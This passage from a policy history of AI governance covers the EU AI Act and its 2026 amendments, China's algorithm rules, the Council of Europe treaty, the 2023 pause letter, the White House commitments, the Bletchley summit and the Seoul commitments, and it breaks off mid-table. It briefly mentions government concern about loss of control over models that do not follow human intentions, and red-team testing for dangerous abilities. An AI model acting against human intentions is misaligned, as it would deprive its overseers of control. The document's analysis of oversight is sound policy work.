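The Parliament and the Council of member governments kept this structure but raised the number of banned practices from four to eight and extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. They also gave people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation and added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

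### What became of the seven requirements

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with the latest changes marked. Most of the experts' requirements have a counterpart in the Act, though rarely a complete one.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Legal duty in the Act | What remained voluntary or went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
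| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor a high-risk system, override it and stop it | |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose | |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers must manage the quality of the data behind high-risk systems | Privacy remains mainly a matter for data-protection law |
| Transparency | Developers must keep technical records and write instructions for users; people must learn when they are talking to a machine | |
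| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers must look for bias in their data and correct it | Diverse design teams and consultation with the people affected |
| Social and environmental well-being | Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use | Almost everything else |
| Accountability | Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, and authorities can impose fines | Outside audits, for most stand-alone systems |

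The lawmakers kept less of the sixth requirement than of any other. They encouraged companies to write voluntary codes on environmental sustainability, but did not require the maker of a high-risk system to limit the system's effects on the climate, democratic debate or society at large. The experts' guidelines had covered all of these subjects.

The scope narrowed even more. The experts intended their seven requirements to apply to every AI system, but most of the duties in the table apply only to high-risk ones. A shop's recommendation system can be unfair or hard to understand without breaching those duties.

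Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the bank from the earlier debate over transparency will have to tell loan applicants that it uses an AI system to score them. A rejected applicant can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but cannot demand the source code. The system doesn't need an outside audit either. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an independent check, and developers of the rest certify their own systems.

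### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk systems are general. A developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and needs a technical standard to know what that means in practice. Companies that follow an official European standard are legally presumed to comply.

Those standards were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Some national governments were also slow to appoint authorities to enforce the law.

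EU legislators therefore changed the timetable. The Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. They entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

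| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on "nudification" and child-abuse imagery; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, sixteen months later than planned |
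| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys, a year later than planned |

The delay will last beyond these dates for some systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows a type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before its deadline to stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early. If the bank's supplier launches its credit-scoring product by November 2027 and then leaves the design alone, the rejected applicant may wait years for the Act's protection.

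Legislators also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

The ninth ban, by contrast, covers apps built to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Although most of the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, this ban makes a developer responsible for what the system can do, even if nobody intended it.

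Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. She is right that most of the high-risk duties survived, so companies that found them excessive in 2024 will still object in 2027. But the postponement also affects the people the duties were meant to protect, who will wait longer for that protection.

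### China's faster route

China also published principles in 2019. In May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and an industry alliance. In June a committee under the science ministry issued eight principles, including fairness, privacy, controllability and "agile governance".

The Beijing principles call for respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", so Wallach and colleagues overstate the difference from Western principles when they write that the Beijing principles put "harmony" in the place of human rights. Chinese and Western principles used much the same vocabulary in 2019, and the two sides diverged more clearly once they wrote rules.

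At the end of 2021, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and three other agencies issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos, products or news a person sees. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use what they know about customers to charge some of them unfairly high prices. They must also promote "mainstream" values, which in practice means those of the Communist Party. Delivery platforms must take account of couriers' pay and rest when their software assigns orders. A service that could sway public opinion must register its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of starting.

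The regulator published its first list of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November it issued rules on synthetic images, audio and video, which require labels on content that might mislead people.

China thus had binding rules in force less than three years after its principles, while the EU's first bans came almost six years after its own. Chinese regulators could move quickly because they did not need a parliament's consent and dealt with one kind of technology at a time. It is doubtful that the 2019 principles influenced the rules much. A different agency wrote the rules, drawing on its long experience of controlling online content. Public anger had also been growing over price discrimination and over delivery schedules that pushed couriers to ride dangerously.

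### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe began to study a possible AI treaty in 2019 and opened one for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Canada, Japan, the United States and other non-members helped to negotiate the treaty.

Countries that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's list of main obligations includes giving people enough information to challenge a decision based on AI, a way to complain to an authority, and notice when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must also assess risks repeatedly and be able to ban particular uses.

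These duties bind public authorities and the companies that work for them. For the rest of the private sector, each country may either apply the treaty's provisions directly or take "other measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A committee of the member countries will review compliance, but no court can enforce the treaty.

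The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories in October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, and no EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, the three will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The treaty binds nobody until it takes effect, and even then it will add little for companies in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to them through the AI Act.

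### Did agreement on principles delay the law?

Supporters of broad non-binding agreements argue that these prepare the way for binding ones, because states can try out a commitment before making it formal. Wallach and colleagues note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force when the UN adopted it in 1948, and they think AI is too urgent to wait for a treaty. *Soft law 2.0* adds that soft law is especially useful between countries, where legislation is less of an option.

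OECD guidelines have influenced legislation before. *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the technology-industry blog Project DISCO, notes that the organisation's 1980 privacy guidelines underlie many later privacy laws. But moving from guidelines to law can be slow. The EU did not adopt its first general data-protection law until 1995, fifteen years after the guidelines.

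The clearest sign of the OECD's influence on AI law is its definition of an "AI system". Its members agreed on new wording in November 2023, and EU legislators used almost the same words in the AI Act. The Council of Europe's negotiators did much the same in their treaty. These similarities are direct textual evidence that one document shaped another, which nobody has produced for the Asilomar AI Principles. A shared definition also benefits companies that sell in several countries, because the laws then cover the same products.

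The opposing argument is that principles let governments appear to act while they put off harder decisions. Britain offers some support for this. In March 2023 its government published five AI principles that built on the OECD's, and at first declined to write them into law. But ministers already preferred light regulation, and might have avoided legislating even without the principles.

The EU's timeline gives the accusation little support. More than nine years will pass between the guidelines of April 2019 and August 2028, when the last of the high-risk duties take effect. The EU had guidelines but no legislative proposal for only two of those years. Negotiating the law took over three more years, and then companies and authorities needed standards and time to prepare. Most of the delay came from making and applying binding law. The accusation is more persuasive against governments that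 endorsed the OECD or UNESCO principles and never proposed a law.

### General-purpose models and dangerous abilities

None of the texts that governments adopted or proposed before 2022 required developers to test general-purpose models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The OECD's members had mentioned foreseeable misuse, and the EU's experts had told developers to think about malicious users, but neither group described a test or said what result should stop a release.

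The Commission's 2021 proposal missed the problem because it classified systems by intended purpose. OpenAI's customers, for example, could use GPT-3 to write advertisements or sort job applications. A customer who built a recruitment tool with it would have had to meet the high-risk duties, but OpenAI, as the maker of the underlying model, would have had none unless it intended a high-risk use. A developer would not intend its model to help with weapons. China's rules and UNESCO's impact assessment also missed the problem. China's rules covered what people see online, and UNESCO's assessment was designed for particular systems and their effects on rights and society.

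The governments' texts barely covered catastrophic risk or self-improving systems, although some researchers had agreed on principles about both at Asilomar in 2017. The omission was understandable in 2019, when language models could barely write a coherent page and officials were responding to harms that had already occurred, above all discrimination and intrusive surveillance. If the Asilomar principles influenced the OECD or UNESCO, they did so on subjects that many other lists of principles also covered.

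EU governments first proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, and the Parliament added its own version the next year, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Under the final Act, the EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

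These duties have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for them. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament's researchers point out that following the code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

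## The year 2023 and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. The principles that governments had adopted since 2019 barely dealt with such general-purpose models. Researchers, companies and governments tried to address these models during the rest of 2023, first with a call for a moratorium and finally with a summit at Bletchley Park.

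### A call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, published an open letter on 22 March. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They set several terms:

- The pause should be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors".
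- Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them.
- Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".
- If the laboratories could not pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and companies could keep selling their existing models.

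The letter opened with one of the 2017 Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its possible effects. The signatories wrote that this was not happening. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now." They were asking the industry to live up to principles that research leaders at several AI companies had endorsed.

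The signatories made less use of the biologists' example. In a footnote, they listed earlier work that society had halted, including human cloning and experiments that make germs more dangerous. They left out the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, although it was the best-known case of scientists pausing their own research. Another footnote cited the OECD's AI principles as "legal precedent", but the principles are not binding and so are not legal precedent.

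More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented.

No pause followed the 2023 letter, and in November the British government was expecting "considerably more powerful models" the next year. This was partly because the letter was largely a request to other people, whereas the biologists of 1974 had put off experiments of their own. The letter's limit was also hard to apply, because it gave no measure of a model's power and developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A biologist could tell in advance whether an experiment would put a toxin gene into a plasmid.

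Companies also had more to lose than the biologists. A developer that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals, so the demand that everyone take part gave each developer a reason to wait for the others. Some research funders had backed the 1974 pause, but the money for large AI models came from companies and investors who expected a return.

That left a government moratorium as the fallback, but the British government ruled out any such measure that same month. Its white paper on AI, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on such models because this might stifle innovation.

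The letter changed the debate. Damian Collins, a Conservative member of Parliament, cited it when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Within three months, one of its signatories was running the British government's work on AI safety.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

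These executives had not agreed to pause, but they could sign the May statement without changing anything their companies did, because it named a priority but called for no action. It was also short enough that people who disagreed about the remedy could agree on it.

The statement had a traceable effect on policy. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the largest developers were warning of such risks.

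### What companies promised the White House

President Biden's administration asked companies for something more specific. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises:

1. to have staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave before release, and test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
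2. to share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. to develop watermarks or other means of identifying sound and images made by AI;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
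8. to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. At first they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so every model on sale in July was exempt. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have signed without ever having to do anything. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

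Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the signatories kept their word. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Apple had joined in July of that year, bringing the number of signatories to 16.

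The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the leading developers had founded in 2023. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measures how much an outsider could confirm, which was nothing for roughly half of the questions. A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to disclose its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly developed models of their own and had little to protect. A high score does not prove that the promises changed anything either, since a company may have tested its models before it signed. The White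 House had created no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each one within about six months of making it.

Some observers had seen the promises as a stopgap from the start. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, called them a valuable first step but wrote that binding regulation had to follow (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

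### The Hiroshima code and the American order

On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 governments issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks the governments had held under Japan's presidency. Developers that follow the code are expected to reduce risks, invest in security, share information responsibly and report vulnerabilities. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* notes that the code and the White House commitments both cover adversarial testing, watermarks and fairly detailed public reports. The code therefore added little for companies that had signed the White House commitments in July.

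The code got seven governments behind similar expectations. A policymaker involved in several of the international talks told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research centre, that binding international rules were unlikely soon. The policymaker saw the code as a common language that allies could develop first and offer to other countries later, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

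President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day. It covered discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on workers, among other subjects. It also required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. This requirement exempted models trained with less than a set amount of computation.

Unlike the code and the July commitments, the order was binding. But it only required developers to report their test results to the government, and a developer whose tests went badly did not have to meet any safety standard. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments formally stayed in place.

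### Why Britain called a summit

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed an international summit on AI ethics, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Nothing came of it until May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. He announced one in June and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

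Britain had less influence over AI than the United States, with its companies, or the EU, with its large market, but it could still bring others together. Sunak also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring investment and jobs. Earlier in the year his government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to build British capability and spread the use of AI. It now turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to lead it.

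In his October speech, Sunak argued that governments should be involved because only the developers were testing AI for safety. He said that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

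Sunak nevertheless decided against legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, and he responded by giving the state its own testers so that it could learn about AI before legislating.

### Why the summit was about frontier AI

The organisers defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, explained that the organisers would concentrate on misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that did not share human values and intentions.

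The summit's organisers left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to existing talks at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, to avoid duplicating that work. As at Asilomar in 1975, the narrow agenda also made agreement easier, particularly with China attending.

Because the definition compares each model with the best of its time, a model can stop being "frontier" when a rival model surpasses it, even though it remains just as able to help someone make a weapon.

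### Who attended each day

Matt Clifford, one of the chief organisers, had expected about 100 people because of the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the actual attendance at about 150.

The UK government's guest list, published the day before the summit, names 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. It also names 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The government invited the organisations behind both the pause letter and the extinction statement. It also invited the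 Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, one of the critics whose absence from the 2017 meeting Blue and Hogan had noted.

On 1 November the whole group discussed the risks of frontier AI and then what governments, companies and scientists should do about them. The next day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of political leaders or their deputies, heads of AI companies and some representatives of civil society. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023) noted that neither President Biden nor President Macron came. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States.

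### China's part

Sunak had at first described the summit as open to "like-minded" countries, according to The Independent. When he invited China, members of his own party objected, including his predecessor Liz Truss. He answered that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also on the guest list.

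On the first day Wu shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China joined the summit's declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had a right to develop and use the technology. Henshall (2023) explains in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that the remark about rights alluded to restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the United States had tightened two weeks earlier.

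China's role on the second day is less clear. Britain did not list it among the participants in the leaders' meeting, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. But according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, the Chinese ministry said afterwards that he had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had explained that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. China did not support the understanding on testing reached that day, and its ministry declined to explain why.

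Observers disagreed about how much China's signature meant. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Time that anyone who thought the two powers were coming together was missing "the forest for the trees", given the economic conflict over chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their hostility. Trager is right that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest, but the nuclear treaty imposed binding obligations. The Bletchley text required so little of China that signing it is poor evidence of what else China might accept.

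### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI and then turns to its everyday risks. The countries recognised a need to address issues including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, and called all of them "critically important". They also mentioned manipulated and deceptive content.

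The declaration's longest passage on risk concerns frontier AI. The countries saw substantial danger that people might misuse the models on purpose or that the models might fail to follow human intentions. One reason they gave for these dangers was that nobody fully understands the models' abilities, which makes those abilities hard to predict. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The strongest phrase in the declaration is "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

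This was a marked change from the intergovernmental texts of 2019 and 2021, which had hardly mentioned catastrophe. But it was milder than the May statement, because the countries did not mention extinction. They also left out self-improving systems (a subject of the 2017 principles) and military uses of AI.

The countries' undertakings were much weaker than their description of the danger.

| Subject | What the countries agreed | What they left open |
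|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risks | To identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them | Which risks are serious enough to require action |
| National policy | To develop policies based on risk and collaborate "as appropriate" | Whether to legislate and how to classify risks, since approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" |
| Developers | That developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and should be open about their plans to deal with harmful abilities | Which tests to run, who sees the results and what result is unacceptable |
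| Research | To support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Who belongs to it and who pays |
| Further talks | To keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024 | Whether later meetings should write binding rules |

Almost every commitment in the Bletchley Declaration has a qualification that leaves the decision to each state. The countries also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so a government that preferred not to regulate could cite the declaration in support.

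The agreement still had some value. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first time that all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk. Governments that signed in November 2023 could no longer dismiss the possibility of catastrophic harm as science fiction without contradicting themselves. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one.

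### Testing by governments

The main outcome of the second day was an understanding that governments should help test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the EU and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It also lists the participating companies, none of them Chinese: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

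The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, including tests for dangerous abilities. Developers would remain responsible for running their own tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate the models developed in their countries. "Depending on their circumstances", they planned to pay for public testers and work towards common methods. They also planned to share results with other countries where a company would release the model, if they could do so safely.

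British officials described the understanding on testing in increasingly firm terms. The testing statement, which Britain issued as chair, contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. According to the chair's summary, companies agreed to "support" independent testing of the next versions of their models, and Britain welcomed commitments to let its new institute test them before release. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government reported "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested". Holding a company to its commitment would first have required establishing which version it had accepted.

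Suppose a company trains a model in 2024 that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If the company gives the British institute access, the institute may discover the problem and tell the company. The British government may also warn other countries where the company plans to release the model. Unless a national law applies, the company then decides whether to release it. The summit participants had not agreed how early testers should get a model, what result should stop a release, or who decides if the company and the testers disagree. Under the 1975 rules, by contrast, a biologist who found a toxin gene in a DNA fragment was supposed to stop cloning it.

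Some participants wanted to go further. According to the chair's summary, they put forward these ideas for future summits:

- turning the voluntary commitments into law in due course;
- presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe;
- letting governments test models during training as well as afterwards;
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly;
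- requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

The second idea would have settled the case of the virus by requiring the company to prove the model safe before releasing it. The biologists of 1975 had leaned toward a similar approach. The participants at Bletchley discussed the idea but did not adopt it.

### Two safety institutes

Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government launched it at the summit. The institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, and its first job was to prepare tests in time for the models that companies would release in 2024. The government wanted it to examine everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, and to make its work widely available.

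Harris announced an American institute in a speech in London on 1 November. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that already had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The institute was to turn that framework into practical evaluation methods and guidance that other agencies could use in writing rules. CSIS described the British institute as more focused on frontier research and the American one as more focused on carrying out policy.

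Both institutes could examine a model and advise, but neither was a regulator. The British institute had no power to demand access to a model or to block its release. It relied on the companies, which had already agreed to give Britain what Sunak called "privileged access" to their models. Unlike NIH in the 1970s, it had no grants to withhold from those who ignored it.

### A scientific report

The declaration committed its signatories to developing a shared scientific understanding. To that end, at the summit, Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a signatory of the 2017 principles, to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which he would write with a group of academics. Countries at the summit would nominate experts to an advisory panel, and all of them, including China, welcomed the plan.

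Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. Canada and France had used the same model for the Global Partnership on AI, but the new project had a narrower task, a single named chair and the next summit as its deadline. Brookings points out that the comparison is weak in one respect, because AI changes faster than the climate and a scientific review of it can go out of date much sooner.

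The report was the most durable kind of non-binding outcome the summit could have produced. Governments that disagreed about regulation could still use the same evidence, and countries outside the testing group could take part.

### The companies' safety policies

The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so, and on 27 October the government published its own overview of good practice for comparison. These were the same companies, or parts of them, that had made the first promises to the White House in July.

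Unlike the July announcement, the policies let outsiders examine each company's own account of what it did. At the summit, participants urged all frontier developers to publish such policies and develop them further. But the companies wrote the policies themselves and could rewrite them, as Google later did with its pledge on weapons. Companies met the request because it required little of them and because any that refused would have stood out just as the world's attention turned to Bletchley.

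### The critics and the organisers' replies

In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity. They included Amnesty International, the British trade union federation TUC and international union bodies representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), a post for one of the groups that coordinated the letter, sets out the signatories' complaints.

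They argued that the government had concentrated on remote dangers while AI was already harming people. They mentioned workers "fired from your job by algorithm", people whom lenders unfairly profiled by postcode, and discredited methods of predicting crime. The government answered that other forums were better placed to deal with such harms. In the chair's summary, it added that participants wanted to tackle these harms as energetically as the frontier risks, and that work on one did not exclude work on the other.

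The reply is sound for loan applicants in the EU, where legislators were then finishing a law that covers credit scoring. It is less convincing for Britain, which had chosen to rely on existing regulators and non-binding principles. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, also feared that talk of extinction could distract governments from more ordinary harms. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once prepared for a catastrophic "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. The comparison shows that such a mistake is possible, but not that AI's extreme risks are equally unreal, and Martin himself thought somebody should monitor them.

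The signatories' second complaint was about the guest list, and they wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. The organisers replied that a useful discussion had to be small, and that they had consulted more widely beforehand. They had held four official events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and had taken questions from the public online. The UK government wrote in its summary of this consultation that the views it heard had "helped shape" the discussions.

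The guest list supports part of the complaint. It includes no trade union, although participants discussed jobs. But the AI Now Institute and Mozilla both supported the letter and were on the guest list, so the organisers had not excluded all their critics. Consultation also gives people less influence than a seat at the meeting, since the organisers decide what to do with the answers. Nobody at Bletchley had a role like that of the residents on the Cambridge review board of 1976.

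A third objection was that the companies were too close to the process. The critics described frontier AI as "systems built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Three company heads had urged Sunak to hold a summit, and the leading companies took part in the session on how governments would test their products. Martin noted a suspicion that established companies welcomed regulation because new competitors would find it harder to bear. Sunak's defence was that public testers would end the companies' monopoly on judging their own models. Such testing required the companies' cooperation, because they owned the models and no law obliged them to give testers access. The organisers therefore had good reason to invite the companies, but governments also had reason to acquire powers that did not depend on the companies' goodwill.

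Finally, critics complained that nothing was binding. In Science Media Centre comments on Sunak's October speech, one expert saw no "actual mechanism" to limit harm and expected companies to go on assessing themselves. Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on the most powerful AI and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". Martin agreed that the texts were thin but argued that the real alternative was no summit at all. He thought the event was really a conference and that calling it a "summit" had raised false hopes.

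Martin's defence is reasonable for the international meeting, since 28 countries were unlikely to agree a treaty in two days, but it does not explain why Britain passed no law of its own. Sunak's argument that nobody understood the technology well enough is a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, which might have been wrong within a year, but a poor reason to avoid a duty to disclose. The American order of 30 October required companies to report large training runs and the results of safety tests, and officials did not need to understand a model to ask for that. The British government could have asked Parliament for similar powers while its institute learned how to test models, but it chose to rely on the companies' consent.

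## What became of the Bletchley agreements, 2024 to 2026

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and companies agreed to meet again, study the risks of frontier AI together and test new models. All three efforts continued in some form, but the later summits focused more on investment and access to AI. Legislators in Brussels and California made some of the companies' promises binding. By the autumn of 2026, people inside the leading companies were asking for stricter rules than any summit had produced.

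### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain held the first follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, setting out the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. Each company would still make its own decision about whether to release a model, but it would have stated in advance what results should stop it.

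Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds that governments could share, with proposals due by the next summit. The statement from that summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, included no shared thresholds.

| Summit | Main result | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies promise safety policies with thresholds; ministers promise to work on shared ones | China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement |
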